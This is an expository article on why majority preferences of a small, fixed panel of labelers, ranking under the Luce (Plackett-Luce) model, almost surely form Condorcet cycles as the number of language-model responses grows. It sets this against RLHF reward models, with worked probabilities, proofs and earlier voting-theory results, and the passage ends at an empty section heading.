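# Condorcet cycles under the Luce model as the number of responses grows

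## What are Condorcet cycles and the Luce model?

Suppose a small, fixed panel of people ranks responses from a language model, and each person's ranking varies at random according to the Luce model, a standard statistical model. As the number of responses grows, the panel's majority preferences become nearly certain to contain a Condorcet cycle, in which most of the panel prefer response A to response B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

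In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved this for every panel of three or more people. They first posted the work in March 2025, and the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted it. Voting theorists call the circle a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century.

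Condorcet cycles are relevant to language models because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's judgements of its responses and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response one number, with higher numbers meant for the responses people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers. The method is now one part of a larger training process and is used mostly for qualities that are hard to define, such as style. A reward model cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, whichever of A and C the majority prefers.

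Voting theorists have studied these cycles for decades, mostly for elections with a few candidates and many voters, and they often let the number of voters go to infinity. With language models, by contrast, a developer can pay only a limited number of people to judge the responses to one prompt, but can sample as many different responses as they like. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the number of labelers (the people who rank the responses) at m and let the number of responses, n, grow. They acknowledge that labelers in practice rank only a few responses at a time, so the n responses are best thought of as the pool of responses the model could give, which no labeler ranks in full.

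### Three labelers and three responses

The smallest example needs three labelers and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Write y₁ ≻ y₂ for "y₁ ranks above y₂".

| Labeler | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ |
| 2 | y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁ |
| 3 | y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ |

Labelers 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, labelers 1 and 2 prefer y₂ to y₃, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer y₃ to y₁. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each labeler has an ordinary ranking from best to worst, because a different pair of labelers forms each majority. Whichever response the panel chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

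One response *beats* another when more than half of the labelers prefer it, and the *majority relation* is the full list of which responses beat which. A *Condorcet cycle* is a chain of three or more responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other. The panel above has no Condorcet winner, but changing one labeler's ranking can create one. If labeler 3 switches to y₃ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₁, then y₂ beats y₁ with the votes of labelers 2 and 3. Since y₂ still beats y₃, it is now the Condorcet winner, and the cycle is gone.

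A set of responses can contain a Condorcet cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which y₄ beats all the others while y₁, y₂ and y₃ beat one another in a circle. A set without a cycle always has a Condorcet winner when no pair of responses ties, which an odd number of labelers guarantees.

The probability of a cycle depends on how the rankings arise. The traditional assumption, called *impartial culture*, is that each labeler independently draws one of the n! possible rankings with equal probability. With three responses, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6. This simplifies the calculations, but it also means that no response is better than any other on average, which is hard to believe when one response answers the question and another misses it.

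In their March 2025 version, Liu and colleagues defended impartial culture by arguing that opinions about subjective prompts, split by age, gender or cultural background, may come close to it. In their later version, they acknowledge that the assumption can be unrealistic. They keep impartial culture as a starting point and add the Luce model, in which some responses can be better than others.

### The Luce model

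In the Luce model, each response i has a positive weight λᵢ, and a labeler ranks the responses from the top down. The probability that a response takes first place is its weight divided by the total weight of all the responses. The labeler fills each later place by the same rule, using only the responses that remain. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim (2023), in *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library*, describe the same process as drawing balls of different weights from an urn, one at a time, without putting any back.

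The probability of the ranking y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₙ is therefore

P = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) × λ₂/(λ₂ + … + λₙ) × … × λₙ₋₁/(λₙ₋₁ + λₙ).

For any other ranking, the formula is the same with the weights in that ranking's order. Take three responses with weights 3, 2 and 1:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability | In sixtieths |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |
| y₁ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₂ | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 10 |
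| y₂ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₃ | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 15 |
| y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁ | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 |
| y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 6 |
| y₃ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₁ | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 4 |

The most likely ranking orders the responses from heaviest to lightest, and the least likely ranking reverses that order. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this holds in general, because swapping two adjacent responses so that the heavier one falls below the lighter one lowers the ranking's probability. The model still allows considerable disagreement, since the lightest response, y₃, is ranked first with probability 1/6, and all three rankings from the circular panel above have positive probability.

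Only the ratios between weights matter. Weights of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same table, because the common factor cancels in every fraction. If all the weights are equal, the product becomes 1/n × 1/(n−1) × … × 1/2, which is 1/n!. Impartial culture is therefore a special case of the Luce model.

Liu and colleagues make two assumptions about the weights. First, the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, A and B, however many responses there are. No response's weight can then be more than B/A times another's, which rules out a list where one response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. Second, every labeler has the same weights, so two labelers with opposite rankings have made different draws from the same distribution and do not differ in their underlying tastes.

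### Ranking by random times

A second method generates rankings with exactly the same probabilities and is often easier to work with. Each response i has a clock that rings once, after a random wait Uᵢ. The waits are independent, and the chance that clock i has not rung by time t is e^(−λᵢt). This is the exponential distribution with rate λᵢ, and its average wait is 1/λᵢ. The responses are ranked in the order their clocks ring, earliest first. With rates of 3, 2 and 1 per hour, the average waits are 20, 30 and 60 minutes, so y₁ ranks first more often than either of the others.

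To see why this gives the Luce model, start with first place. Write Λ for the sum of all the rates. The chance that clock i rings before every other clock is

∫₀^∞ λᵢe^(−λᵢt) × e^(−(Λ−λᵢ)t) dt = λᵢ/Λ.

The first factor is the density for clock i ringing at time t, and the second is the probability that no other clock has rung by then. The result, λᵢ/Λ, is the Luce probability that i ranks first.

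The probabilities for second place follow from the fact that exponential waits are memoryless. If a clock with rate λ has been silent up to time t, the chance that it stays silent for a further time s is e^(−λ(t+s))/e^(−λt) = e^(−λs), the same as for a new clock. So once the first clock has rung, the others can be treated as starting again from zero, and the next ring comes from clock j with probability λⱼ divided by the sum of the remaining rates. Repeating this step down the list gives the Luce formula one factor at a time. For y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ in the example, y₁ rings first with probability 3/6 and y₂ then rings before y₃ with probability 2/3, which gives 1/3 as before.

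Chatterjee and colleagues derive the formula differently. They write the probability of U₁ < U₂ < … < Uₙ as a multiple integral and integrate over the times one by one, from the latest to the earliest. Each integration produces one of the denominators.

The clocks are useful because their times are independent, unlike places in a ranking, where only one response can come first. Liu and colleagues rely on this independence when they bound the probability of a Condorcet winner.

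The same rankings also come from scores. Any exponential wait with rate λᵢ is a standard exponential wait E (one with rate 1) divided by λᵢ. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log Uᵢ = log λᵢ + Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = −log Eᵢ.

The chance that Gᵢ is at most g is the chance that Eᵢ is at least e^(−g), which is exp(−e^(−g)). This is the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Taking minus the logarithm turns the earliest time into the highest score. So a labeler who gives each response the score log λᵢ, adds independent Gumbel noise and ranks by the total produces Luce rankings.

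That makes the Luce model a *random-utility model*, in which a labeler draws a random score for each response and ranks the responses by score. For weights of 3, 2 and 1, the fixed parts of the scores are about 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst responses, so labelers often rank a lower-weight response above a higher-weight one.

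Psychologists had long used random scores, usually with normally distributed noise, before John Yellott connected them to the Luce model in 1977. As *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) recounts, Yellott also showed the converse, that independent noisy scores of this kind yield Luce rankings only if the noise is Gumbel with the same spread for every item. Normal noise therefore gives a different model.

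### Luce or Plackett-Luce?

Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that their Luce model should not be confused with the "Plackett-Luce" model, but their formula is the one that other researchers call Plackett-Luce.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) define the Plackett-Luce probability of a ranking of K responses with rewards r as a product. Each factor is exp(r) for the response that takes the next place, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the responses not yet placed. Setting λᵢ = exp(rᵢ) gives the Luce formula. Alipour and Goyal (2026) also use the name Plackett-Luce for this top-down procedure in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. For the probability of a single ranking, "Luce" and "Plackett-Luce" therefore refer to the same distribution. Economists call a common version of it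 the rank-ordered logit.

*Permuton and Local Limits for the Luce Model* (Borga, Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2025), which Liu and colleagues cite for the model, records the place of each item, while some earlier work records the item in each place. This changes only the notation. More importantly, Alipour and Goyal let each voter have their own utilities, so a theorem about labelers who all share one set of weights does not automatically carry over to their voters.

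The model is also called the Plackett-Luce model because the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett presented it independently, in 1959 and 1975 respectively, according to *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024). In psychology, it was used for experiments in which people rank shades of red by brightness, or tones by pitch, and may answer a little differently the next time. Luce supposed that each item has a true weight and that answers vary because they are drawn at random according to these weights.

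Luce also derived the model from the axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on the other options. Critics have disputed that axiom ever since, and it has an obvious weakness for language models, where two responses can be near-copies that give the same answer in slightly different words. A real labeler would probably rank near-copies side by side. In the Luce model their clocks run independently, so one can easily rank near the top and the other near the bottom. A long list of responses sampled from a single language model may well contain many near-copies.

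### The chance that one response ranks above another

Because the clocks are independent, the comparison between two responses involves only their own two clocks. The integral used for first place, with just i and j in it, gives

P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

This is the *Bradley-Terry probability*, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 3/5, y₂ to y₃ with probability 2/3, and y₁ to y₃ with probability 3/4. The first of these can be checked against the table of six rankings, where the three rankings that place y₁ above y₂ have probabilities 20/60, 10/60 and 6/60, which add up to 36/60, or 3/5.

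The formula is also the usual basis for reward models. If the reward of a response is the logarithm of its weight, then the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ−rⱼ))).

Lambert explains that developers fit the reward model to make labelers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Labelers sometimes rank K responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Developers can then split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and treat each pair as a comparison. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, although fitting the full ranking formula uses the data more efficiently.

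Bradley-Terry probabilities cannot form a cycle. The odds that a labeler prefers yᵢ to yⱼ are λᵢ/λⱼ, so the odds multiply along a chain. For example, if the odds are 3 to 2 for y₁ over y₂ and 2 to 1 for y₂ over y₃, they are 3 to 1 for y₁ over y₃. Around a closed loop, every weight appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product is 1 and the odds cannot all be better than even. Any cycle among labelers who share the same Luce weights must therefore come from the particular rankings they happen to draw.

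## How can labelers who follow a Luce model produce a cycle?

Liu and colleagues proved that labelers who follow the Luce model almost certainly produce a cycle once there are enough responses. This happens even though most people who follow the model prefer the heavier of any two responses that differ in weight, and majorities that follow the order of the weights cannot form a cycle.

The two results are compatible because they concern different groups. Majority preferences follow the weights in the whole population of possible labelers, but they can form a cycle among the few people who happen to be on the panel.

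### The population and the panel

The Luce model gives every ranking a probability, which we can think of as the share of a very large population that holds the ranking. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) also treat a population as a probability distribution over rankings and a voter as one ranking drawn from it. The *population preference* between two responses is the preference that more than half of the population holds. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002), in *A general concept of majority rule*, extend majority rule to probability distributions and random-utility models in this way. The *panel preference* is the majority view among the m labelers drawn from the population.

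Under the Luce model, the population preference has no cycles and also satisfies a stronger condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃. Then y₁ is at least as likely to rank above y₃ as it is to rank above y₂, because λ₃ ≤ λ₂, and at least as likely to rank above y₃ as y₂ is, because λ₁ ≥ λ₂. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), this property holds for both the Bradley-Terry model and the standard model with normal noise.

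A weaker property is enough to order the responses. It requires that if y₁ ranks above y₂ with probability at least one half, and y₂ above y₃ likewise, then y₁ ranks above y₃ with probability at least one half. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that this condition holds exactly when the pairwise probabilities give an order from best to worst, with ties allowed. In impartial culture, where all the weights are equal, every pair ties in the population.

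A small panel can easily depart from this order. If a share q of the population holds the minority view on a pair, then a panel of three sides with the minority when two or three of its members hold that view, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. For responses with weights 3, 2 and 1:

| Pair | Share of the population that prefers the heavier response | Chance that a panel of three prefers the lighter one |
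|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ | 3/5 | 35.2% |
| y₂ and y₃ | 2/3 | 25.9% |
| y₁ and y₃ | 3/4 | 15.6% |

Each of the three labelers can hold any of six rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 possible panels. Adding up their probabilities shows that the panel's majorities match the population's order on all three pairs only 42.0% of the time. They produce a different ranking 54.6% of the time and a cycle the remaining 3.3%.

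A panel of three is therefore more likely than not to disagree with the population on at least one pair of responses, and a cycle is one of the rarer ways for this to happen. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, study how often the result of a vote in a sample matches the majority preferences of the population in elections. Tsetlin and Regenwetter (2003), in *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations*, suggest that unknowingly acting on a wrong majority relation may harm society far more than cycles do. The same concern applies to a panel of labelers, because a developer who has the full rankings can spot a cycle but can't tell a wrong order from a correct one.

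Liu and colleagues do not always distinguish the population's preference from the panel's. They write 𝒫(y ≻ y′) for the aggregate preference and define it as "the expected fraction of individuals who prefer y over y′". Under the Luce model, this expected fraction is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which can never produce a cycle. In their proofs, however, they calculate 𝒫 as the fraction of the m sampled labelers who prefer y, which varies from panel to panel. With three labelers, this fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it can never equal the population's 3/5. In their theorems on cycles, they assume that "the population" satisfies the Luce model, but their conclusions are about the panel.

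The distinction also explains why two theorems in the paper seem to contradict each other. The first is that cycles become nearly certain under the Luce model, whose pairwise probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form. The second is that there is always a Condorcet winner when preferences have the Bradley-Terry form and no pair ties. The second theorem requires the fractions themselves to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The population's fractions do, but the first theorem is about the panel's fractions, which need not.

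### The chance that three labelers form a cycle

The cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁ needs three majorities. With three labelers, each majority takes at least two votes, so the cycle takes at least six. Each labeler can contribute at most two of these votes, because no ranking can place y₁ above y₂, y₂ above y₃ and y₃ above y₁. Three labelers can therefore contribute at most six votes, which is just enough.

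Since the cycle needs every available vote, each labeler must contribute exactly two, each majority must be two to one, and each labeler must dissent from a different majority. The labeler who disagrees that y₃ is better than y₁ ranks the responses y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃. The other two rankings must be y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁ and y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂. The three rankings are rotations of one order, because moving the top response to the bottom turns each into the next. Three labelers therefore form this cycle only if each holds a different rotation.

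The probability of a cycle now follows from the definition of the Luce model. Write Λ for λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃. The three rotations have probabilities

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃) = λ₁/Λ × λ₂/(λ₂ + λ₃),

P(y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁) = λ₂/Λ × λ₃/(λ₃ + λ₁),

P(y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂) = λ₃/Λ × λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂).

The labelers draw their rankings independently, so the chance that labelers 1, 2 and 3 hold these rankings in this order is the product of the three probabilities. Each weight appears twice in the numerators, which gives

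(λ₁λ₂λ₃)² / [Λ³(λ₁ + λ₂)(λ₂ + λ₃)(λ₃ + λ₁)].

There are 3! = 6 ways to assign the three rankings to the three labelers, and all of them have this probability. The cycle can also run the other way, with y₁ beating y₃, y₃ beating y₂ and y₂ beating y₁. It then needs the rotations of y₁ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₂, and multiplying their probabilities gives the same expression. Counting both directions gives twelve equally likely cases:

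P(cycle) = 12(λ₁λ₂λ₃)² / [(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)³(λ₁ + λ₂)(λ₂ + λ₃)(λ₃ + λ₁)].

The two directions are equally likely because the formula treats the three responses alike. This holds when the weights are 3, 2 and 1, even though one direction then goes against the population on one pair and the other goes against it on two.

With equal weights of 1, the formula gives 12/(27 × 8) = 1/18, or about 5.6%. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, who use 17/18 as the probability of no cycle with three labelers and three responses under impartial culture. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the numerator is 12 × 36 = 432 and the denominator is 216 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 12,960, so the probability is 1/30, the 3.3% found above.

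The probability of a cycle is at most 1/18 for any choice of weights. The average of three positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so Λ³ ≥ 27λ₁λ₂λ₃. Each sum of two weights is likewise at least twice the square root of their product, so the three sums multiply to at least 8λ₁λ₂λ₃. The denominator is then at least 216(λ₁λ₂λ₃)², and the probability is at most 12/216 = 1/18. It equals 1/18 only when all three weights are equal.

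Tsetlin et al. found a similar pattern for elections with three candidates. Among populations with no majority cycle of their own, impartial culture makes a cycle in the sample most likely as the number of voters sampled grows without limit. They conjecture that this is also true for more than three candidates.

As the weights spread apart, the probability falls quickly:

| Weights of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | Probability that three labelers form a cycle |
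|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.56% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3.33% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 2.49% |
| 9, 3, 1 | 0.83% |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.54% |
| 10, 1, 1 | 0.29% |
| 100, 10, 1 | 0.007% |

In the three rotations, every response takes each place once. A cycle therefore needs someone to rank the worst response first and someone to rank the best response last. In one direction of the cycle these are two different labelers, and in the other a single labeler does both. Two closely matched responses are not enough to make a cycle likely. With weights of 10, 10 and 1, the panel may well be split between y₁ and y₂, but a labeler ranks y₃ first with probability only 1/21.

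Still, the probability is above zero for any positive weights, which becomes important when there are many sets of three responses to consider.

### Pairwise probabilities are not enough

How often people prefer each response in a pair does not, in general, determine how often a panel forms a cycle. Ouaguenouni and colleagues illustrate this with two populations. In one, all six rankings of three options are equally common. In the other, half the people hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so their pairwise comparisons look the same.

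However, a panel of three labelers forms a cycle with probability 1/18 when drawn from the population with six equally common rankings, and never when drawn from the two opposed camps. In the second case, at least two of the labelers come from the same camp, so their shared ranking wins every comparison.

If labelers tossed a separate fair coin for each pair instead of ranking the responses, the majorities on the three pairs would be independent. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the probability of a cycle would be 1/4. Liu and colleagues criticise a 1973 analysis by Blin for making this kind of assumption, with even odds on every pair and no requirement that each person's preferences form a ranking. Requiring rankings reduces the probability to 1/18, because a person who prefers y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃ must also prefer y₁ to y₃.

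In the Luce model, the pairwise probabilities determine the probability of a cycle. If a labeler prefers yᵢ to yⱼ with probability p, then λᵢ/λⱼ = p/(1 − p), so the pairwise probabilities give all the ratios between the weights. These ratios determine the probability of every ranking. But this depends on the Luce model being right about whole rankings as well as about pairs.

### Four labelers

With four labelers, a cycle of three responses is impossible. A majority requires at least three labelers, so the cycle's three majorities need at least nine votes. Each labeler can contribute at most two, for a total of eight.

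Liu and colleagues prove that every panel of three or more labelers, except a panel of four, can form a cycle of three responses if its members divide suitably among the three rotations. For example, five labelers can contribute ten votes and need nine, while six can contribute twelve and need twelve.

The Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved a more general result in 1979, which explains the exception in another way. A cycle needs a majority for each of its steps, and no labeler can belong to all of these majorities, since that person's own ranking would then be circular. With four labelers, each majority leaves out at most one person. Three majorities therefore leave out at most three people, and someone belongs to all of them. With four majorities, everyone can be left out once, so a cycle of four responses is possible:

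| Labeler | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₄ |
| 2 | y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₄ ≻ y₁ |
| 3 | y₃ ≻ y₄ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ |
| 4 | y₄ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ |

Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁, each by three votes to one. The cycle needs twelve votes and each of the four labelers can contribute at most three, so, as with three labelers, everyone must contribute the maximum. Each labeler must therefore rank the responses in a different one of the four rotations.

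Such a panel is rare. Under impartial culture, four labelers ranking four responses can form 24⁴ = 331,776 equally likely panels. Four responses can form a cycle in six ways, counting both directions, and each cycle's four rotations can be assigned to the labelers in 24 ways. That makes 144 such panels, or 1 in 2,304, which is the figure Liu and colleagues use in their proof for this case. For Luce weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same method gives about 1 in 8,200.

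### Ties when the panel is even

In the four-response cycle, two labelers prefer y₁ to y₃ and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The responses y₂ and y₄ also tie. These ties allow a cycle of four to exist without a cycle of three inside it.

Without ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose that y₁ and y₃ do not tie in the same cycle of four. If y₃ beats y₁, then y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, and if y₁ beats y₃, then y₁, y₃ and y₄ form one. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of argument to reduce cycles of any length to cycles of three. They state the result without ruling out ties, but the panel above shows that it can fail when ties are allowed. This does not affect their main theorems, because Liu and colleagues treat the case of four labelers separately and look for cycles of four there.

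Ties are common in small panels with an even number of labelers. A panel of four ties on a pair with probability 37.5% when the population is evenly divided on that pair, and about 35% when it is divided 60 to 40. Ties can also leave a panel with neither a cycle nor a Condorcet winner. For example, if two labelers hold one ranking and two hold its reverse, every pair ties.

Whether there is a cycle can also depend on how ties are treated. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 both rank y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃, labeler 3 ranks y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁, and labeler 4 ranks y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂. Then y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃, both by three votes to one, while y₁ and y₃ tie. There is no cycle, and a reward model can score y₁ above y₂ and y₂ above y₃ without contradicting any majority. But breaking the tie in favour of y₃ creates a cycle.

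Liu and colleagues argue that a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie without affecting their analysis. This is right for their theorems, which count only cycles made of strict majorities, because breaking the remaining ties cannot remove such a cycle. But it can change the probability of a cycle for a given number of labelers. For four labelers and three responses in impartial culture, that probability is zero if ties are left unbroken. If a fair coin decides each tie, counting over the 1,296 possible panels gives 31/288, or about 10.8%, nearly twice the probability for three labelers.

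## Why do cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows?

Three labelers form a cycle on three given responses with probability at most 1/18. But n responses contain n(n−1)(n−2)/6 sets of three, or *triples*, and a cycle in any triple is a cycle among the n responses. Ten responses contain 120 triples, and a hundred contain 161,700.

With equal weights, each triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, so the expected number of cyclic triples is n(n−1)(n−2)/108. This is 6.7 for ten responses, 63 for twenty and about 9,000 for a hundred.

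A large expected number does not prove that a cycle is likely, because a few unusual panels could account for most of the cyclic triples. Cyclic triples do cluster somewhat, because triples overlap. If the four triples among four responses were independent, at least one would form a cycle with probability 1 − (17/18)⁴, or 20.4%. The exact figure is 17.0%, according to *Condorcet's Paradox* (Gehrlein, 1983), a review of research on how often cycles occur. Liu and colleagues avoid the overlap by using only triples that share no responses.

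### The two theorems

Their Theorem 2.2 is about impartial culture. For any panel of three or more labelers and any n ≥ 3,

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither m nor n.

Theorem 2.3 is about the Luce model with all weights between A and B. For a panel of three labelers, or of five or more,

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − exp(−(A²/6B²)^m × (n−2)/3).

A panel of four has its own version:

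P(cycle) ≥ 1 − exp(−(A³/24B³)⁴ × (n−3)/4).

In every case, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added. Liu and colleagues proved this in March 2025, but only for impartial culture.

### The proof

We can divide the n responses into ⌊n/3⌋ triples that share no members, where the brackets mean rounding down. The first triple is y₁, y₂ and y₃, the second is y₄, y₅ and y₆, and so on, with one or two responses left over if n is not a multiple of three.

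A cycle in one of these triples does not change the chance of a cycle in another. In the version of the Luce model with random times, each labeler has a separate clock for each response. The panel's majorities within the first triple depend only on the clocks for y₁, y₂ and y₃, and those within the second depend only on the clocks for y₄, y₅ and y₆, so no clock affects both.

The next step is to find a minimum probability for a cycle in each triple. Every panel size except four allows a cycle when the labelers divide suitably among the three rotations, for example 2, 2 and 1 for a panel of five. Decide in advance which labeler should hold which rotation. A labeler who should hold y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ does so with probability

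λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) × λ₂/(λ₂ + λ₃) ≥ A/3B × A/2B = A²/6B²,

because the numerators are at least A and no weight in the denominators is above B. The same minimum applies to the other rotations. Since the labelers draw their rankings independently, all m of them hold the right rankings with probability at least (A²/6B²)^m. Call this number p.

Each triple therefore avoids a cycle with probability at most 1 − p. Because the triples are independent, these probabilities multiply:

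P(no cycle) ≤ (1 − p)^⌊n/3⌋ ≤ exp(−p(n−2)/3).

The second inequality holds because 1 − p is at most e^(−p) and rounding n/3 down lowers it by at most 2/3. Subtracting the bound from 1 gives the theorem. Cycles outside the chosen triples can only raise the true probability.

Four labelers cannot form a cycle of three, so Liu and colleagues divide the responses into sets of four instead. A ranking of four responses has probability at least A/4B × A/3B × A/2B = A³/24B³. If each of the four labelers ranks the responses in a different, preassigned rotation, the set contains a cycle of four. The rest of the proof is the same.

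Theorem 2.2 needs a further argument because its constants are the same for every panel size, while p, which is 1/6^m with equal weights, shrinks as the panel grows. Liu and colleagues use the central limit theorem for panels of five or more. The votes for y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁ each average half the panel. As the panel grows, the three margins approach a joint normal distribution in which each pair has correlation −1/3. All three margins are then positive with a fixed probability above zero, so the chance of a cycle cannot fall towards zero. The smaller panels are finite in number and each has a positive chance of a cycle, so the smallest of these chances is a positive lower bound for all of them.

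That limiting probability is about 4.4% for each direction of the cycle, or 8.8% in total. This matches a formula that Guilbaud stated without proof in 1952 and that Gehrlein derives in the review. With unequal weights, no minimum holds for every panel size, because a large enough panel almost always follows the population's order on a given triple.

### Earlier results

According to Gehrlein, Blin's *Intransitive Social Orderings and the Probability of the Condorcet Effect* (1973) proved that, under impartial culture with infinitely many voters, the probability of majorities without a cycle goes to zero as the number of alternatives grows.

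In their March 2025 version, Liu and colleagues credited Blin with an exact formula for the probability of a cycle in this case:

1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2).

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of responses and two possible winners for each pair, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible outcomes. Only n! of these have no cycle, one for each possible order of the responses. The formula assumes that all outcomes are equally likely. Liu and colleagues explained that comparisons such as y₁ with y₂ and y₁ with y₃ tend to become independent as the panel grows.

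This explanation is wrong for impartial culture. For three responses, the formula gives 25%, but the true limit is 8.8%. The correlations in Liu and colleagues' own proof do not disappear as the panel grows. The formula fits separate coin tosses for each pair, which Gehrlein calls *random culture*, so Liu and colleagues' later criticism of Blin is justified. Their theorems do not depend on the formula.

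*Voting Anomalies, the Number of Voters, and the Number of Alternatives* (Kelly, 1974) examines impartial culture with a finite number of voters. Gehrlein's review includes Kelly's theorems that, for panels of three or more, adding either one alternative or two voters always lowers the chance that the majority relation is transitive.

May proved in 1971 that the chance of a Condorcet winner among three voters goes to zero as the number of alternatives grows. An odd panel without a Condorcet winner must have a cycle, so May's result implies that three voters almost certainly produce a cycle when there are many alternatives. Kelly's theorem about adding two voters extends this to every larger odd panel. Liu and colleagues prove an exponential rate, include even panels and, most importantly, allow unequal weights.

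There is less evidence from actual votes. Gehrlein describes Niemi's 1970 study of 22 university elections with 3 to 36 candidates, which suggested that cycles become more likely as the number of candidates increases. But among the 18 elections with six or fewer candidates, Niemi found only one strict cycle and three that involved ties. In another study, Jamison randomly drew small panels from students' rankings of presidential candidates, soups and European cities. With three to six items and up to 15 people, cycles generally appeared in 2% to 40% of the panels.

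### How many responses are enough?

The bound in Theorem 2.3 shows that cycles eventually become nearly certain, but it greatly overstates how many responses this takes. The calculations from here on do not come from Liu and colleagues.

With three labelers and equal weights, the bound reaches 95% when (n−2)/3 is at least 216 × log 20, which requires 1,944 responses. The number is this large because the proof counts only one of the twelve panels that form a cycle on a triple, out of 216 panels in total. Counting all twelve gives the exact probability of 1/18, so the chance of no cycle is at most (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. This falls below 5% with 53 triples, or 159 responses.

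Fewer than 159 responses are needed, because the calculation ignores triples that mix responses from different chosen triples. Dividing the responses into sets of four captures some of these. For three labelers, Gehrlein gives a probability of 0.8298 that four responses contain no cycle. The probability that 17 separate sets of four all have no cycle is then 0.8298¹⁷, or about 4.2%, so 68 responses are enough. By Kelly's theorem, larger odd panels under impartial culture are even less likely to have no cycle among four responses, so 68 responses are enough for them too.

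The general bound becomes much weaker as the panel grows. With five labelers and equal weights, it requires about 70,000 responses for 95% certainty, but the exact probability of a cycle shows that 126 are enough. The bound is so loose because it counts only one of the 6⁵ = 7,776 possible panels on each triple, although 540 of them form a cycle. The probability of a cycle on a given triple is therefore 6.9%, which is higher than the 5.6% for three labelers.

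Unequal weights weaken the bound further. If the heaviest response has twice the weight of the lightest, the bound requires about 124,000 responses with three labelers and about 72 million with five. No developer collects that many responses to one prompt, so the theorem would have little practical importance if these figures were realistic.

Panels of four are a special case, and with equal weights their version of the bound requires about 4 million responses. Using the exact probability of a cycle in a set of four, 1/2,304, reduces this to 27,604. Here too, counting only separate sets leaves out most of the possible sets of four. Seventeen responses contain 2,380 such sets, so the expected number that form a cycle of four is already above one.

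### Why unequal weights make little difference

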